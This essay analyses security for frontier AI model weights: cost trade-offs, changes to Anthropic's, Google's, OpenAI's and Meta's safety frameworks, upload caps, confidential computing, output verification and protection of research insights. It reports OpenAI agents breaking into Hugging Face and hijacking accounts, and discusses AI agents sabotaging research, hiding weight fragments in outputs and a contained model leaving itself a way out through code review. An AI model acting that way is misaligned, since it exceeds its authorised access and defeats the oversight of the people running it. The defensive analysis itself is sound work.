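The calculation so far assumes that delay is the only harm strong security does. Some people worry that strong security would also hide dangerous work from everyone outside the company doing it. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, its chief executive, Clem Delangue, said that AI safety "won't be solved by any single company working in secret", Conger reports in *Autonomous Threat*.

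Later events supported him. In September 2026 Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller, an independent researcher in Germany, found that OpenAI's agents had hijacked two Hugging Face accounts as early as 13 May, two months before the main attack, and used them to probe the site. OpenAI had disclosed part of this activity, but researchers who reviewed it thought the activity went further than the company had reported. Outsiders also found other incidents, some of which OpenAI acknowledged only afterwards, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI’s rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses*.

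These outsiders could see the agents' activity because it reached public websites. A working air gap would have kept the agents off those sites, so there would have been less to discover and less harm done. Outsiders would miss problems that stay inside the company, such as a model that deceives its developers or quietly sabotages their research. They can't see much of that today either, because companies already keep their strongest models and internal records private. Strong security would mainly make it harder to give outsiders access later, because every inspector would need clearance or an escort.

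Restricting access to weights could also hurt defenders. When Hugging Face investigated the attack, safeguards on Claude models wrongly flagged its work as an attack and blocked it, so it turned to open-weight models, CBS News reports. In July more than 70 companies, including Google and Microsoft, urged policymakers not to prohibit open weights, arguing that defenders need models comparable to those of attackers. This is a good reason not to restrict models of ordinary ability. It is a weaker reason for the few most capable models, because their developers can still give defenders access without publishing the weights.

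Other governments would also not know how close a foreign laboratory is to automating its research. They may assume the worst, and hurry their own work or try sabotage. Brundage mentions the view that the best the world can hope for is something like mutually assured destruction, in which rivals hold back because each could wreck the other's project. That would require each side to be able to observe and sabotage the other's work, and a laboratory at SL5 would try to prevent both.

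Gekker and colleagues suggest that security hardware could provide some of the missing assurance. If a tamper-proof module held the weights, other states could verify a developer's commitments about where the model runs and who may use it. That would help with an agreement about deployment. But foreign governments wouldn't learn from the module what the model can do or what its developers are working on, so inspectors and published test results would still be necessary.

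Even a small loss of oversight could cancel the net benefit of strong security. If *p* is 1%, strong security in the worked example is worth $40 billion to the public in avoided catastrophes and costs $16.8 billion in delay, a net gain of $23.2 billion. That gain would disappear if the chance of an equally large disaster inside the laboratory, one that outsiders might otherwise have caught, rose by 0.23 percentage points.

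## What companies decided when the requirements became expensive

A developer that would bear little of the damage from a theft has a reason to relax its security rules once they become expensive. Anthropic has relaxed its rules twice, in 2025 for employees with access to the weights and in 2026 across the whole policy. Google and OpenAI wrote frameworks that allow them, under certain conditions, to accept less security than the frameworks otherwise call for.

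### The insiders Anthropic left out

In May 2025, Anthropic was about to release Claude Opus 4 and could not rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic scientific training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Its Responsible Scaling Policy called for ASL-3 protection of such models, which meant their weights had to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts" at theft.

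On 14 May, Anthropic narrowed the range of attackers its security requirements cover. Its policy had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" among insiders. Version 2.2 excluded all sophisticated insiders and everyone compromised by a state. In its public list of policy versions, Anthropic (2026) calls this "a minor revision" to a footnote.

The change was larger than it sounds, because the footnote defines a "sophisticated" insider by access rather than skill. The term means anyone who has access to systems that process the weights or can request temporary access. The standard therefore still covered employees who would have to break into those systems, but not those who could get access legitimately.

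Critics suspect that Anthropic made the exception because it could not meet the earlier wording in time. They also say the exception weakens protection against outsiders, since a hacker who takes over an exempt employee's account gets the same access. Anthropic's standard still covers criminal hackers, however they get in. But a defence that stops a hacker with an employee's access would also stop many employees, so it is hard to promise protection against such hackers while exempting employees.

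Anthropic explained the change by the dangers that ASL-3 was meant to address. The weapons danger arises when many people can use a model without safeguards. Anthropic thought this was more likely to happen through a universal jailbreak, a way of wording requests that reliably gets past the safeguards, than through theft, and that few employees were capable of theft. The other danger was that models able to automate junior research work would sabotage the company from within, which generally doesn't require stealing anything.

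This is a fair argument about what is most likely, but one employee who stole the file and published it would give everyone a model without safeguards, so a small number of possible thieves is only partly reassuring. The explanation also does not account for the timing. Anthropic had the same dangers in mind when it published version 2.1 of the policy only six weeks earlier, and that version did not include the wider exception.

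Karnofsky (2026), in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, gives an account that fits the timing better. He works at Anthropic and later led the rewrite of the policy, though he writes in his own name. He says some people thought ASL-3 required protecting the weights from theft even by technical staff with authorised access, a requirement he considers unrealistic in the time the company had. Others thought it required much less, and he thinks Anthropic probably meets that lower standard even without its new limits on outbound data. His account supports the critics' view that Anthropic could not meet the stricter reading. It doesn't prove that Anthropic changed the text for that reason, since part of the company may never have read it strictly.

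The exempt employees still faced controls, and Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes more than 100 new ones. Anyone who needs access to the weights has to use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval, and the permission expires automatically. Anthropic was therefore still trying to stop these insiders, though it no longer promised to. Under the new text, it could release Opus 4 that month and declare the standard met, whereas the earlier text would have required a company that fell short to postpone the model or admit the gap.

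### Whether a cloud provider is an insider

A critic later argued on an online forum that Anthropic did not meet even the revised standard, which promises protection against "corporate espionage teams". Anthropic's models run in data centres that belong to Amazon, Google and Microsoft. If a senior executive at one of these companies approved a theft, the team carrying it out would have almost unlimited physical access to the machines that hold the weights.

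An Anthropic employee replied that this threat was out of scope because the policy excludes insiders with access, which the employee took to include people at a data centre who have access to the machines. The critic answered that "insiders" plainly means people who work for Anthropic, and that none of the roughly five to 15 people consulted had read it otherwise. The critic estimated that the broad reading exempts 2,000 to 3,000 people, rather than the 50 to 100 that readers of the policy would have expected.

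The wording supports the critic. The footnote about insiders is attached to the phrase "internal employees", and Anthropic treats its cloud partners separately, as third parties that must maintain equivalent controls. The employee has the better case on the size of the danger. The worry at this level was mainly terrorists, and a large American company is unlikely to steal a model for terrorists. Another participant in the debate pointed out that the theft would be a serious crime that could permanently damage the company. The critic agreed that it was improbable, putting the chance that any of the three would consider an attempt worth the risk within a year at about 6%. But the standard lists kinds of attacker and makes no exception for those with little motive.

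The employee agreed to press for clearer wording. Version 3 of the policy has no such list of attackers. For models at this level, it calls for "precautions against opportunistic theft". That wording makes the dispute about espionage teams irrelevant, but it is also a weaker commitment.

### The promise Anthropic withdrew

According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the original policy committed Anthropic to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level. Anthropic later added an exception that allowed it to lower its protections if a competitor passed a threshold without equivalent ones, as long as Anthropic acknowledged the overall risk and pressed the US government to act.

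Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect in February 2026, removed the commitment to pause. It separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of competitors from what it recommends to the whole industry. They differ most for models that automate research. For these models, Anthropic recommends security near SL4 and controls to keep even a company's chief executive from using them to cause a catastrophe. The recommendation therefore covers insiders that ASL-3 leaves out. Anthropic's own plan includes experimental security projects and central records of its AI development, with AI systems searching those records for threats, but it doesn't include a level of protection for the weights.

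In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the change. Tests had rarely shown clearly whether a model was past a threshold, governments had been slow to act, and a single company could hardly meet requirements such as SL5 at the higher levels. Anthropic could have defined the higher levels so that they were easy to meet, but thought this would defeat the levels' purpose.

Anthropic's leadership thought its models might well reach the higher thresholds within two years. Karnofsky sees no plausible way to protect weights from states that soon, except by pausing development, "potentially for years", or by prioritizing security so heavily that the effect would be similar. He doesn't think one company pausing alone would make the world safer, because some companies close behind would see the pause as an opportunity.

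He also argues that the old promise distorted the company's judgement. Anthropic might have had to stop work if it declared that a model had passed one of the higher thresholds, so there was "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that the model had not. He doesn't believe the company's conclusions were unreasonable, but he expects more honest reports now that a bad finding has milder consequences. He writes that the distant goals also failed to motivate staff, who had worked urgently towards ASL-3 but for the next level could only try approaches that were unlikely to succeed or improve security a little at a time.

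Anthropic replaced the promise with a risk report, published every three to six months, which has to describe any gap between the company's security and its own recommendations. If Anthropic goes ahead largely because competitors pose the same risk, the report needs approval from both its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps to choose the board. This partly meets a request from critics of the companies' security plans, who wanted each company to say what security it would consider right if it had no competitors, and to admit when it fell short.

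Other critics consider the change a broken promise. Some recall Anthropic employees telling them that the policy bound the company to the mast, like Ulysses, and say that people chose careers partly because of this. They argue that a company that can rewrite a commitment when it becomes inconvenient has not really made one. Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic is responsible for the impression it gave, but says that a voluntary pause was never a main aim of such policies. He also concedes that "we can't leave this up to the companies", a point some critics wish Anthropic would make much more loudly.

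The only real test since then came in November 2026, when Anthropic declared that it met its own threshold for AI research. Under the 2025 policy, a comparable finding would have required Anthropic to protect against theft by states or pause, but according to informal accounts, its security was no higher than level three. Karnofsky was therefore probably right that an honest finding would come more easily, but it did so because Anthropic was no longer obliged to have the security it recommends for such models.

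Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations, both of which concern models past the research threshold:

- **It is clearly ahead.** Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one.
- **Its competitors are all careful.** Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can show that it has contained the risk.

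Neither promise covers the most likely situation, in which a competitor with weak security is a few months behind. Even when Anthropic is ahead, it will rarely have clear evidence of what others are about to build.

Later versions mostly changed who checks the company. Version 3.1 states more clearly that Anthropic may still choose to pause, but none of these versions restores the general duty to do so. Version 3.2 lets the Trust request outside reviews and approve the reviewers. Version 3.4 requires Anthropic to disclose when it has redacted something from a public report. But it also reduces the staff entitled to a fully unredacted copy, from everyone with regular clearance to at least 200 people. Anthropic says some of the information is too sensitive to share widely, so oversight has become slightly weaker for the sake of security.

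### What happens if everyone follows Google's rule

Google never promised to reach its recommended levels in all circumstances. Under version 3.1 of its framework, it may continue to develop and deploy a model if the weights have the recommended security, or if it judges their security adequate for another reason. Google's example is that the measures already in place "match or exceed the level of security applied to other models" with similar capabilities or risks. It may also decide that the benefits of publishing the weights outweigh the risks.

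Suppose three companies have comparable models that warrant level 4 security, but their actual security is at levels 3, 2 and 2. Google does not specify whether a company must match the best-protected of the other models or just any one of them. If matching any one is enough, all three companies already pass, and the one at level 3 may lower its security to level 2.

If each company has to match the best-protected of its rivals, the result depends on who moves first. If the two companies at level 2 catch up before the leader relaxes its security, all three end up at level 3. If the leader relaxes first, all three end up at level 2, because the leader only has to match its rivals. No company has to reach level 4 on either reading. Once all three have the same security level, each can justify staying there by pointing to the others, however low that level is.

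The rule is stricter for the first company to reach a new capability, because it has no comparable model to point to. But matching a comparable model's security is only an example of a justification, so this company could give another reason for calling its security adequate. The next company could then match whatever the first one chose. By its own assessment, Google has not yet had to make this choice for automated research.

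Companies also can't see one another's security. If each slightly underestimated its rivals' security and relaxed its own to match, security would fall across the industry even though no company meant to undercut the others. If each estimate were a fifth of a level too low, five rounds would lower every company by a full level.

Google argues for the rule on the grounds that strong security at one company does little good if a thief can take an equally capable model from another. It writes that its recommendations will "only be effective if the entire frontier AI field applies them". The chances of theft in the earlier worked example, 50% without strong security and 10% with it, give an idea of how far this is true if we assume that they apply to each company, that thefts are independent, and that the thief needs only one of several equivalent models.

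| Companies with comparable models | Chance of at least one theft if none has strong security | If one has it | If all have it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 75% | 55% | 19% |
| 5 | 97% | 94% | 41% |

If there are two companies, one acting alone achieves 20 of the 56 percentage points they could achieve together, which is still well worth having. If there are five, it achieves only about three of the 56, so Google is nearly right in that case.

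The table suggests that the rule is most reasonable for capabilities that many companies already have, and least reasonable at the top tier, where only one or two may have a model worth stealing. But Google applies the same clause at every threshold, including the one where it recommends exceptional security. The calculation also leaves out the company's own interest in protecting its lead, which does not depend on what its rivals do.

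### OpenAI and Meta

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 also allowed the company to lower its safeguards if a rival's were weaker, but on stricter terms. OpenAI first had to rigorously confirm that another developer had released a highly capable system without comparable safeguards. It also had to judge that lowering its own would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change publicly, and remain "more protective than the other AI developer".

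The last condition makes this rule much better than Google's. Two companies can't both use it against each other, because each would have to be more protective than the other. So a group of careful companies can't use it to weaken their precautions together, as they could if each only had to match the others. The rule still fails if one developer outside the group takes few precautions, because the others may then all reduce theirs to just above that developer's level, provided they judge that the overall risk would hardly change.

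OpenAI's framework was much vaguer about the security itself. Its High standard listed sensible themes but did not say which attackers it should stop, so an outsider could hardly tell whether the company met it. One critic guessed that it amounted to SL2 or slightly better. When the framework's requirements became expensive in 2026, OpenAI paused some of its work and began rewriting the framework, so the rule about rivals may have changed.

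Meta committed to less in its Frontier AI Framework of February 2025, where it promised to protect models in its highest risk tier from theft only as far as was technically feasible and commercially practicable. Meta also made a serious commitment to stop developing such a model until it had reduced the risk. But its promise about theft did not specify an attacker or a level of security, and Meta could do less on the grounds of expense alone. Anyone relying on OpenAI's or Google's rule could point to a promise like this one.

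### Questions to ask about such a decision

Five questions bring out most of the differences between these policies. The table answers them for the three companies with the most detailed rules.

| Question | Anthropic's ASL-3 standard, May 2025 | Anthropic's policy 3.4, July 2026 | Google's framework 3.1, April 2026 | OpenAI's framework, April 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which attacker should it stop? | Listed groups, up to corporate spies and untargeted state programmes | For automated research, the strongest plausible attackers, but only as a recommendation | The attackers in RAND's class for each level | Not stated |
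| Who is exempt? | Insiders with access to weight-handling systems; states that target the company | Actors bound by a credible industry-wide safety regime | Nobody by name | Not stated |
| Who checks? | The company, with hired auditors and testers | The company; its board, the Trust and outside reviewers in some cases | An internal governance body | The company, with internal and independent audits |
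| What happens if the company misses the level? | Pause, unless a competitor has already gone ahead without protections | Publish the gap; delay in two situations | It may judge a lower level adequate | Hold back the model, or lower the standard on strict terms |
| Did it estimate the cost? | Share of staff only | No public figure | No public figure | No public figure |

A promise to stop criminals is worth less if it exempts the employees they would bribe, so readers need to consider the attackers a security policy names together with its exemptions. Comparing each version with the previous one also helps, since Anthropic made its most important change to ASL-3 in a footnote.

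A check is worth most when the reviewer can say publicly that the company failed. Anthropic reports that outside auditors suggested important improvements to its early ASL-3 design, but it doesn't publish their verdict on the finished version. Its current policy provides for a roughly yearly outside review of whether it followed its own procedures, not of whether the weights are safe. The strongest check in the table is the outside review of its risk reports, because those reviewers may disagree with the company in public. However, Anthropic is required to use these reviewers only when a report covers a model past the research threshold and leaves out information that readers would need to judge the risk, or when the Trust asks.

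The consequence of missing a level also has to be one the company would accept. If Karnofsky is right, the threat of a complete pause mostly created pressure to deny that a threshold had been reached. Only requiring a company to publish the gap may be too weak, as the events of late 2026 suggest. A company would be more likely to carry out a penalty between the two, such as postponing one release or keeping the model off its least secure clusters until it has closed the gap.

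The most concrete figure on cost is Anthropic's staffing under ASL-3. It had 5.2% of its employees in security and related roles, at the low end of the 5% to 10% it had expected to need. Anthropic said that new checks on code changes had not significantly slowed its engineers, partly because Claude helped with the reviews. For protection against states, the only estimate is Karnofsky's remark that a pause might last years. A company that lowers its security because of the expense should at least say how much the security would cost, which measures account for most of that, and whether it has tried a cheaper design.

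## Ways to protect the weights at lower cost

The weights are a very large file that hardly anyone needs to read. A company that designs its security around these two facts can impose fewer rules on its staff and their software. How many fewer depends on how the company uses the model.

### A limit on outbound data

The simplest such design is the SL5 draft's hardware cap on how fast data can leave the enclave where the model runs. The cap holds even if an intruder controls every machine inside, so the company has less need to trust every employee and program near the weights, and it could relax some of the reviews and approvals that slow research.

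However, the cap has to let the model's useful output through. Suppose a company runs 30,000 copies of a model as research agents, and the model has a trillion parameters at one byte each, or one terabyte in total. Each copy writes 50 tokens a second, and a token takes up about four bytes. If all this text has to leave the enclave, the cap must allow 6 megabytes a second (30,000 × 50 × 4). A thief who used the whole connection could send the weights out in about 167,000 seconds, just under two days. The theft would take longer if the company let less text out and lowered the cap to match.

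| Share of the agents' text that leaves | Cap needed | Time to send the whole file |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 6 megabytes a second | 1.9 days |
| 10% | 600 kilobytes a second | 19 days |
| 1% | 60 kilobytes a second | 193 days |

A real theft could take more or less time than the table shows. A thief who used the whole connection would block the agents' results, and someone would notice, so a careful thief would use only part of it and take longer. But a thief could also shrink the file first by storing each weight in four bits instead of eight, which would halve the times at some loss of quality.

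Heavy internal use weakens the limit because traffic grows while the weights file stays the same size. With 300,000 agents, letting out 1% of the text would protect the weights for only 19 days. A company automating its research will want to add agents as fast as it can buy chips, so the limit weakens just as the weights become most valuable.

An early proposal for such a cap, published in 2024 by Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to keep AI systems under control, was more optimistic about this. *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* guessed that a company's best model might produce roughly as many tokens over its lifetime as it has parameters. It argued that a company wanting far more output would do better to spend the money on training a better model. The agents in the example, however, would write a trillion tokens, one for each parameter, in less than eight days,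 and 47 trillion in a year.

The upload limit also becomes less effective as customers use the model more. A comment under *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* on the forum LessWrong describes a hypothetical intruder who hides 128 bytes of the weights in every user session. Leaking a 0.64-terabyte model this way would take more than 40 years at 10 million sessions a month, but five or six months at a billion sessions a month.

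Keeping most of the text inside hinders researchers less than one might expect. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* suggests removing the agents' reasoning, combining results and sending out only the necessary information. If 1% of the agents' text were sent out, each agent could still send about 1,800 tokens an hour, or two to three pages. No staff could read more than that from 30,000 agents.

Researchers lose an easy way to check an agent's work. The reasoning text records what the agent tried, which results it discarded and whether it took a shortcut, so anyone who doubts a summary needs to see it. This matters most if the agent might be sabotaging the work, since the same model would often write the summary. Redwood Research proposes storing all the text on site and having another AI system flag parts for review. It would also let approved researchers work on servers next to the model,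 with a separate cap on outbound data, so that large amounts of data never have to leave the site.

Compression could let more text out under the same cap. Redwood proposes placing a weaker model, whose theft the company could tolerate, on both sides of the boundary. The copy inside predicts each token of the strong model's text, and the enclave sends only the information needed to correct the predictions. The copy outside makes the same predictions and uses the corrections to recover the full text. Redwood thought this might reduce the data to 0.1 bits per token, but was very uncertain. At that rate the agents could send out all their text, and it would still take 617 days to send out the weights. At one bit per token it would take 62 days. The saving is probably smallest for the most original work, which the weaker model predicts worst.

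The company could also make the stolen parts harder to fit together. The order of the neurons in a model doesn't affect its answers, as long as the connections move with them. If the company reshuffled the neurons regularly, a thief who took the file in small parts over several months would have parts of many differently ordered files. To get around this, the thief would have to restore a standard order after each shuffle without anyone noticing, or send much more data.

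Even a perfect cap would not stop an intruder from running the model inside the data centre for their own purposes. Redwood considers this less harmful than losing the weights, but still a serious problem. A cap also doesn't stop the theft of small secrets. At 60 kilobytes a second, an intruder could copy out a ten-page description of a new training method in about half a second.

The hardware for an upload cap is fairly simple, but choosing the limit is difficult, and the SL5 draft does not set one. Redwood's writer, who is not a security expert, estimated a chance of about 25% that a cap could, at low cost, force thieves to get past the data centre's physical security, and about 60% that restricting uploads would be useful as one defence among several.

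### Dividing the work

Running a task inside the enclave reduces the data that has to leave it, but the task's software must meet the strictest rules. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* suggests that more work could stay outside if the strongest model wrote only a high-level plan for an experiment and weaker models on the wider network carried it out.

If each of the 30,000 agents wrote one 2,000-token plan an hour, only 67 kilobytes a second would have to leave the enclave. At that rate, a thief would need about 174 days to take the weights. The code for the experiments would never enter the enclave, so nobody would have to test and sign it. Researchers could also watch the experiments in full, because the weaker models would work on the same network as the researchers.

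The drawback is that weaker models do worse work. Anthropic's staff reported about twice the productivity gain with the company's strongest internal model as they had with Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. A company that used its strongest model only for planning, and a weaker one to carry out experiments, could lose up to half the gain if most of that difference came from carrying out experiments, but would lose little if it came from better ideas. The company could test this by having both models carry out the same plans.

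Interpretability research and repairs to a training run cannot be divided this way, so the people who do this work would still have to follow all of the enclave's rules.

Companies already know how to separate networks, so this option needs little new technology. However, it gives no extra protection to the code, results and smaller models on the wider network. In the SL5 draft that network is air-gapped too, so the company saves on reviews and approvals but not on isolation. The company could save far more by connecting the wider network to the internet, but that would put its research methods at greater risk.

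### Chips that hide the weights

With confidential computing, a company has to trust fewer people and programs, because the AI chip decrypts the weights only internally, where the server's main processor cannot read them. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* also requires the chip to keep its keys where the server cannot reach them. Another key, installed at the factory, lets the chip prove its identity and which built-in software it started with, so the company can refuse to send weights to a machine that someone has altered.

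With confidential computing, administrators could maintain the servers without being able to read the weights, so a company would need to vet and supervise fewer of them. Renting data centres would also be easier. Critics complained that Anthropic's security standard exempted thousands of people at its cloud providers. With this protection, none of those people could copy the weights just by controlling the server's software.

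Encryption slows a chip mostly when data enters or leaves it, because the chip calculates with unencrypted numbers. The slowdown should therefore be smallest when the chip does a lot of work on each piece of data, and larger in training, where many chips constantly exchange results over links that the draft also requires to be encrypted.

Encryption could be worthwhile even if it noticeably slowed the chips. Suppose it slowed every chip by 5%, an illustrative figure, and progress slowed in proportion. The company would lose 0.6 months of progress a year, compared with 3.6 months in the earlier example of a 30% slowdown. But it would also lose 5% of its computing power, worth $1 billion on a $20 billion cluster.

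Confidential computing does little to reduce the cost of physical security. The weights have to be readable inside the chip during a calculation, so someone who opens the chip or taps its memory may be able to copy them. Chip makers exclude physical attacks from their security claims, and people who work in a rented data centre have the access needed for such an attack. So a company still has to pay for guards and a hardened building until chips can detect tampering and erase their secrets in time.

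An attacker could also hide a back door in the chip at the factory. The draft requires buyers to test a sample of chips to check that they shut out the server and reject unsigned software. Such tests are better at finding a feature that doesn't work than a flaw that someone has hidden.

Confidential computing is already commercially available, but not yet in the form the draft requires. A tamper-resistant module built for a model's weights is further off. It would work like the devices that protect private keys, but it would need to enclose or control all the chips that run the model, which for a large model means at least several servers.

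If such a module worked, a company could be much less strict about the surrounding software, because no command could extract the weights from the module. An intruder could still use the model through the module, however. The module would also suit finished models better than research, since training changes the weights constantly and interpretability researchers need to look inside the model. The experts whom Gekker and colleagues consulted considered both confidential computing and the module important, but neither is among the six priorities they rated most cost-effective, which include a library of security resources and incident response plans.

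### Checking that the output is genuine

An intruder who controls the machines that run a model can hide pieces of the weights in its answers, for example by choosing particular words. A cap on outgoing data slows this theft but doesn't show which answers have been altered. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to check whether an answer is genuine.

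The method relies on a model's answers being almost completely repeatable. A model chooses each token partly at random, but the random numbers are generated from a starting value called a seed. Someone who has the same weights, question and seed should get nearly the same answer. Small differences remain because chips round numbers as they add them, and the result depends on the order of addition. In the experiments, these differences made more than one token possible at only about 2% of positions.

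The check has three steps:

1. The system records each question, answer and seed.
2. A separate, isolated server picks some of the records at random and calculates how likely the declared model was to choose each token in the answer.
3. The security team investigates answers with too many unlikely tokens.

An intruder who wants to stay hidden can therefore use only the few positions where more than one token would pass. Rinberg and colleagues tested the method on four open models with 3 to 30 billion parameters, using 500 prompts. For the largest, they calculated that less than 0.5% of the outgoing information could carry stolen data. If a company sends out a terabyte of text a day, stealing a one-terabyte model could take about a day without the check, but would take more than 200 days with it.

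This could make the cap much less burdensome. If the same reduction held for the 30,000 agents, the company could let out all their text, including their reasoning, and researchers would not have to work from summaries. A thief who wanted to avoid detection would then need more than a year to steal the weights, instead of two days.

The check needs little computing power. The checking server can process the finished text in one pass instead of writing it again one token at a time. When the texts are short, this uses the chips three to five times as efficiently. Checking every answer would therefore take very roughly a fifth to a third of the computing power the company uses to produce them, and checking one in ten would take 2% to 3%. The choice of which answers to check has to be unpredictable, or the intruder would hide the data in the answers that nobody checks.

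Investigating false alarms might cost more. The paper's abstract gives the false-positive rate as below one in 100, but its list of contributions gives it as one in 10,000. If the rate applies to each token, about 5% of 500-token answers would contain a false alarm at a rate of one in 10,000, and about 99% would at one in 100. Rinberg and colleagues let each company decide how many suspicious tokens justify an investigation.

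The 200-day figure also depends on the strong assumptions that the intruder has no physical access or hidden route out, such as the timing of messages, and can't alter the records or the checking server. That server needs its own copy of the weights, so the company has one more machine to guard. Prompts written to give the model more close choices could raise the leak rate. The main tests leave out speculative decoding, a common way to speed up a model by having a smaller one draft its text. The check covers only what the model writes, so it doesn't help with the recordings and measurements that interpretability researchers take out.

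In its October 2026 update, Anthropic reported a prototype of a similar check, which runs on its production systems and checks that outputs come from a particular set of weights. While building it, the company began signing all its internal token traffic so that it can detect changes made in transit. It has found one rare, harmless fault this way. One of Rinberg's co-authors works at Anthropic.

The prototype shows that a leading company can run such a check without stopping its service. Anthropic doesn't report how much of its output the prototype examines, what it costs or how much it would slow a thief. The company dropped its original name for the project, "provable inference", because it now thinks other approaches can give enough assurance. Strict mathematical proof is too slow to be practical for now. Rinberg and colleagues note that for models the size of Llama 2, an open model from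 2023, such a proof takes hundreds to thousands of seconds per token.

### AI that hardens the software

At the highest security levels, people have to manually inspect the software near the weights. AI could do much of this work and so reduce the delays that security causes. In the earlier example, the reviewer is busy 90% of the time and the average wait is ten hours. If an AI system handled half the requests, the average wait for the rest would fall to 1.8 hours.

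AI can also find flaws before attackers do, and Anthropic has used it to fix thousands in its own systems. Another result indicates that a company can now use AI to test some defences much more often than human experts could. Anthropic built a system that automatically attacks the filters meant to stop its models from helping with biological weapons, and compared it with the best attacks that people had submitted for rewards. The system did better in 23 of 24 comparisons and equally well in the other, and it took one or two days where people had taken weeks or months. However, the test covered filters rather than the software that protects weights, and Anthropic ran it itself.

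Formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a program has a certain property, could save more in the long run. Once engineers have proved that a small program at the enclave's boundary cannot send out more than it should, they don't need to test the program again until it changes. Such proofs have taken too much work for most software, but AI may reduce that work. The experts Gekker and colleagues consulted ranked formal verification ninth in importance, and research into AI that writes more secure code fifth.

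AI also adds to the problem because it produces far more code than people can read, and some of that code is flawed. Hidden instructions in a program could also mislead an AI reviewer. If the reviewer is the model the enclave is meant to contain, the company has to trust it not to leave itself a way out. For the few most critical pieces of software, it would be safer to use a different model, or a proof that a simple program can check. For the rest, AI review is probably already worth using, as long as the cap and the other defences still work when it misses something.

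### Protecting the weights but not the ideas

A company can save the most by not protecting everything to the same level. Insights, the methods behind a model, are the obvious candidates for weaker protection. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues write in their RAND report that a company could reasonably protect its weights at level 4 and its insights at level 2 if it thinks attackers are more likely to go after the weights.

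Insights are much harder to contain than weights because they cannot be confined to hardware. The same training method may exist in code, documentation, slides and the memories of the people who developed it. Important insights can also be brief enough to say aloud. Experts at RAND's workshop said that an idea as important as the attention mechanism, on which nearly all current language models depend, could leak through an overheard phone call or a conversation at a party.

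The RAND researchers list 44 attack vectors, including six specific to insights. These include former employees, people who coax information out of staff, and anyone who can see a researcher's screen. The experts thought even amateurs could exploit some of the 44, such as exposed passwords and careless former employees.

Protecting insights therefore restricts people more than machines. Levels 1 and 2 are mostly ordinary good practice, such as encrypting laptops and telling only the relevant teams about sensitive research. Level 3 adds formal compartments, which are groups of information that only named people may see, and begins to interfere with daily work. The table lists some of the measures that the top two levels add.

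| Area | Level 4 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Where people work | Remote work only from approved, fixed locations | No remote work on insights; living quarters on site |
| Travel and private life | Strict rules for foreign travel; staff report relationships; the company reviews publications and social media use | Further travel restrictions |
| Collaboration | Separate encryption for each compartment; access to the most sensitive insights only in pairs or teams | Nobody works in more than one of the top compartments |
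| Tools | No AI coding assistants that run outside the company's own systems | Mathematically verified system software |
| Leaving the building | Staff go through a screening | No sharing of insights outside approved areas |

The ban on working in more than one top compartment could damage research the most. An engineer has to know about both training and running models to notice that a training trick would also make the finished model run faster. If the two subjects are in separate compartments, nobody can make that connection. The other measures mainly take time and money or drive some people away, but this one would prevent discoveries without anyone knowing they had been missed.

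The experts also disagreed about physical measures, such as soundproof rooms. Those with a background in intelligence mostly considered them essential for defending against states, while some from ordinary cybersecurity doubted that they were necessary or worth the money.

Saving money by protecting only the weights to a high level makes sense if the company's main fear is that a dangerous group will use the model, because such a group could rarely apply stolen methods. Cheap techniques that improve an existing model are an exception. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that these could help a small team get more out of a model that anyone can download, so a company might give such techniques extra protection.

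If the company mainly fears losing its lead to a rival state, the case is weaker. According to figures the RAND researchers cite, the computing power used to train the leading models grows fivefold every year, and better methods make it about three times as effective, so effective computing power grows 15-fold a year. A rival that stole a full year of better methods would gain a factor of three, or nearly five months of progress at that rate. The developer lost about as much from the theft of its weights in the earlier worked example.

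This comparison exaggerates the danger somewhat, because the rival would have discovered some of the methods itself and would still need months to train a model with them. Even so, level 2 is meant to stop opportunistic hackers and would hardly delay an intelligence service. A company that spends heavily to keep a state from stealing its weights but protects its methods only at level 2 should expect to lose much of its lead.

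The case for protecting the weights is stronger when a model can automate research, because a thief with enough chips could use it to rediscover many of its owner's methods and find new ones. Even an ordinary model's weights reveal some of the techniques used to build it, which is one reason the RAND researchers recommend protecting insights in addition to weights, not instead of them. Money spent on securing the weights is therefore not wasted if the company later decides to protect its methods better.

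For most companies, the best choice is probably high security for the weights, level 2 or 3 for most insights, and a few strict compartments for methods that others are unlikely to discover soon. Many discoveries give an advantage for only weeks or months. A laboratory that put all its work under travel bans and separate compartments to protect such discoveries would probably lose more of its lead than it saved.

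## When to build it, and who should pay

Even a company that gives only its weights the highest level of protection needs special buildings, special chips and vetted staff, which take years to prepare. It may not yet know whether it will ever have a model that justifies them. The SL5 Task Force therefore proposes that laboratories prepare now but wait to apply the most burdensome rules until they need them.

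### Preparing early and switching on late

The Task Force wants American laboratories to be capable of SL5 by 2028 or 2029 and to activate it within six months of choosing to, according to the *SL5 Standard for AI Security*. The project's page at the Institute for Security and Technology, which hosts the project, gives three to six months for activation, while the institute's staff biography, *Lisa Thiergart*, gives one to three.

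The length of the activation period matters because a thief can steal the weights before it ends. At the worked example's 50% annual risk of theft, the chance of losing the weights would be 29% during a six-month activation and 6% during a one-month activation. For a company that had prepared nothing and needed three years, it would be 88%.

| Item | Why it cannot wait | What the company pays for now | What it can put off |
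|---|---|---|---|
| Buildings | The shielding and sealed walls are part of the structure | Site, construction, alarms | Escorts; the ban on video calls |
| AI chips | Makers have to design the security features in before production | Early work with chip makers; chips that have the features | Running all work in encrypted form |
| Vetted staff | Background checks and interviews take time, and some may need new legal powers | Vetting for key posts; a workable process for foreigners | Intensive monitoring; two-person approval |

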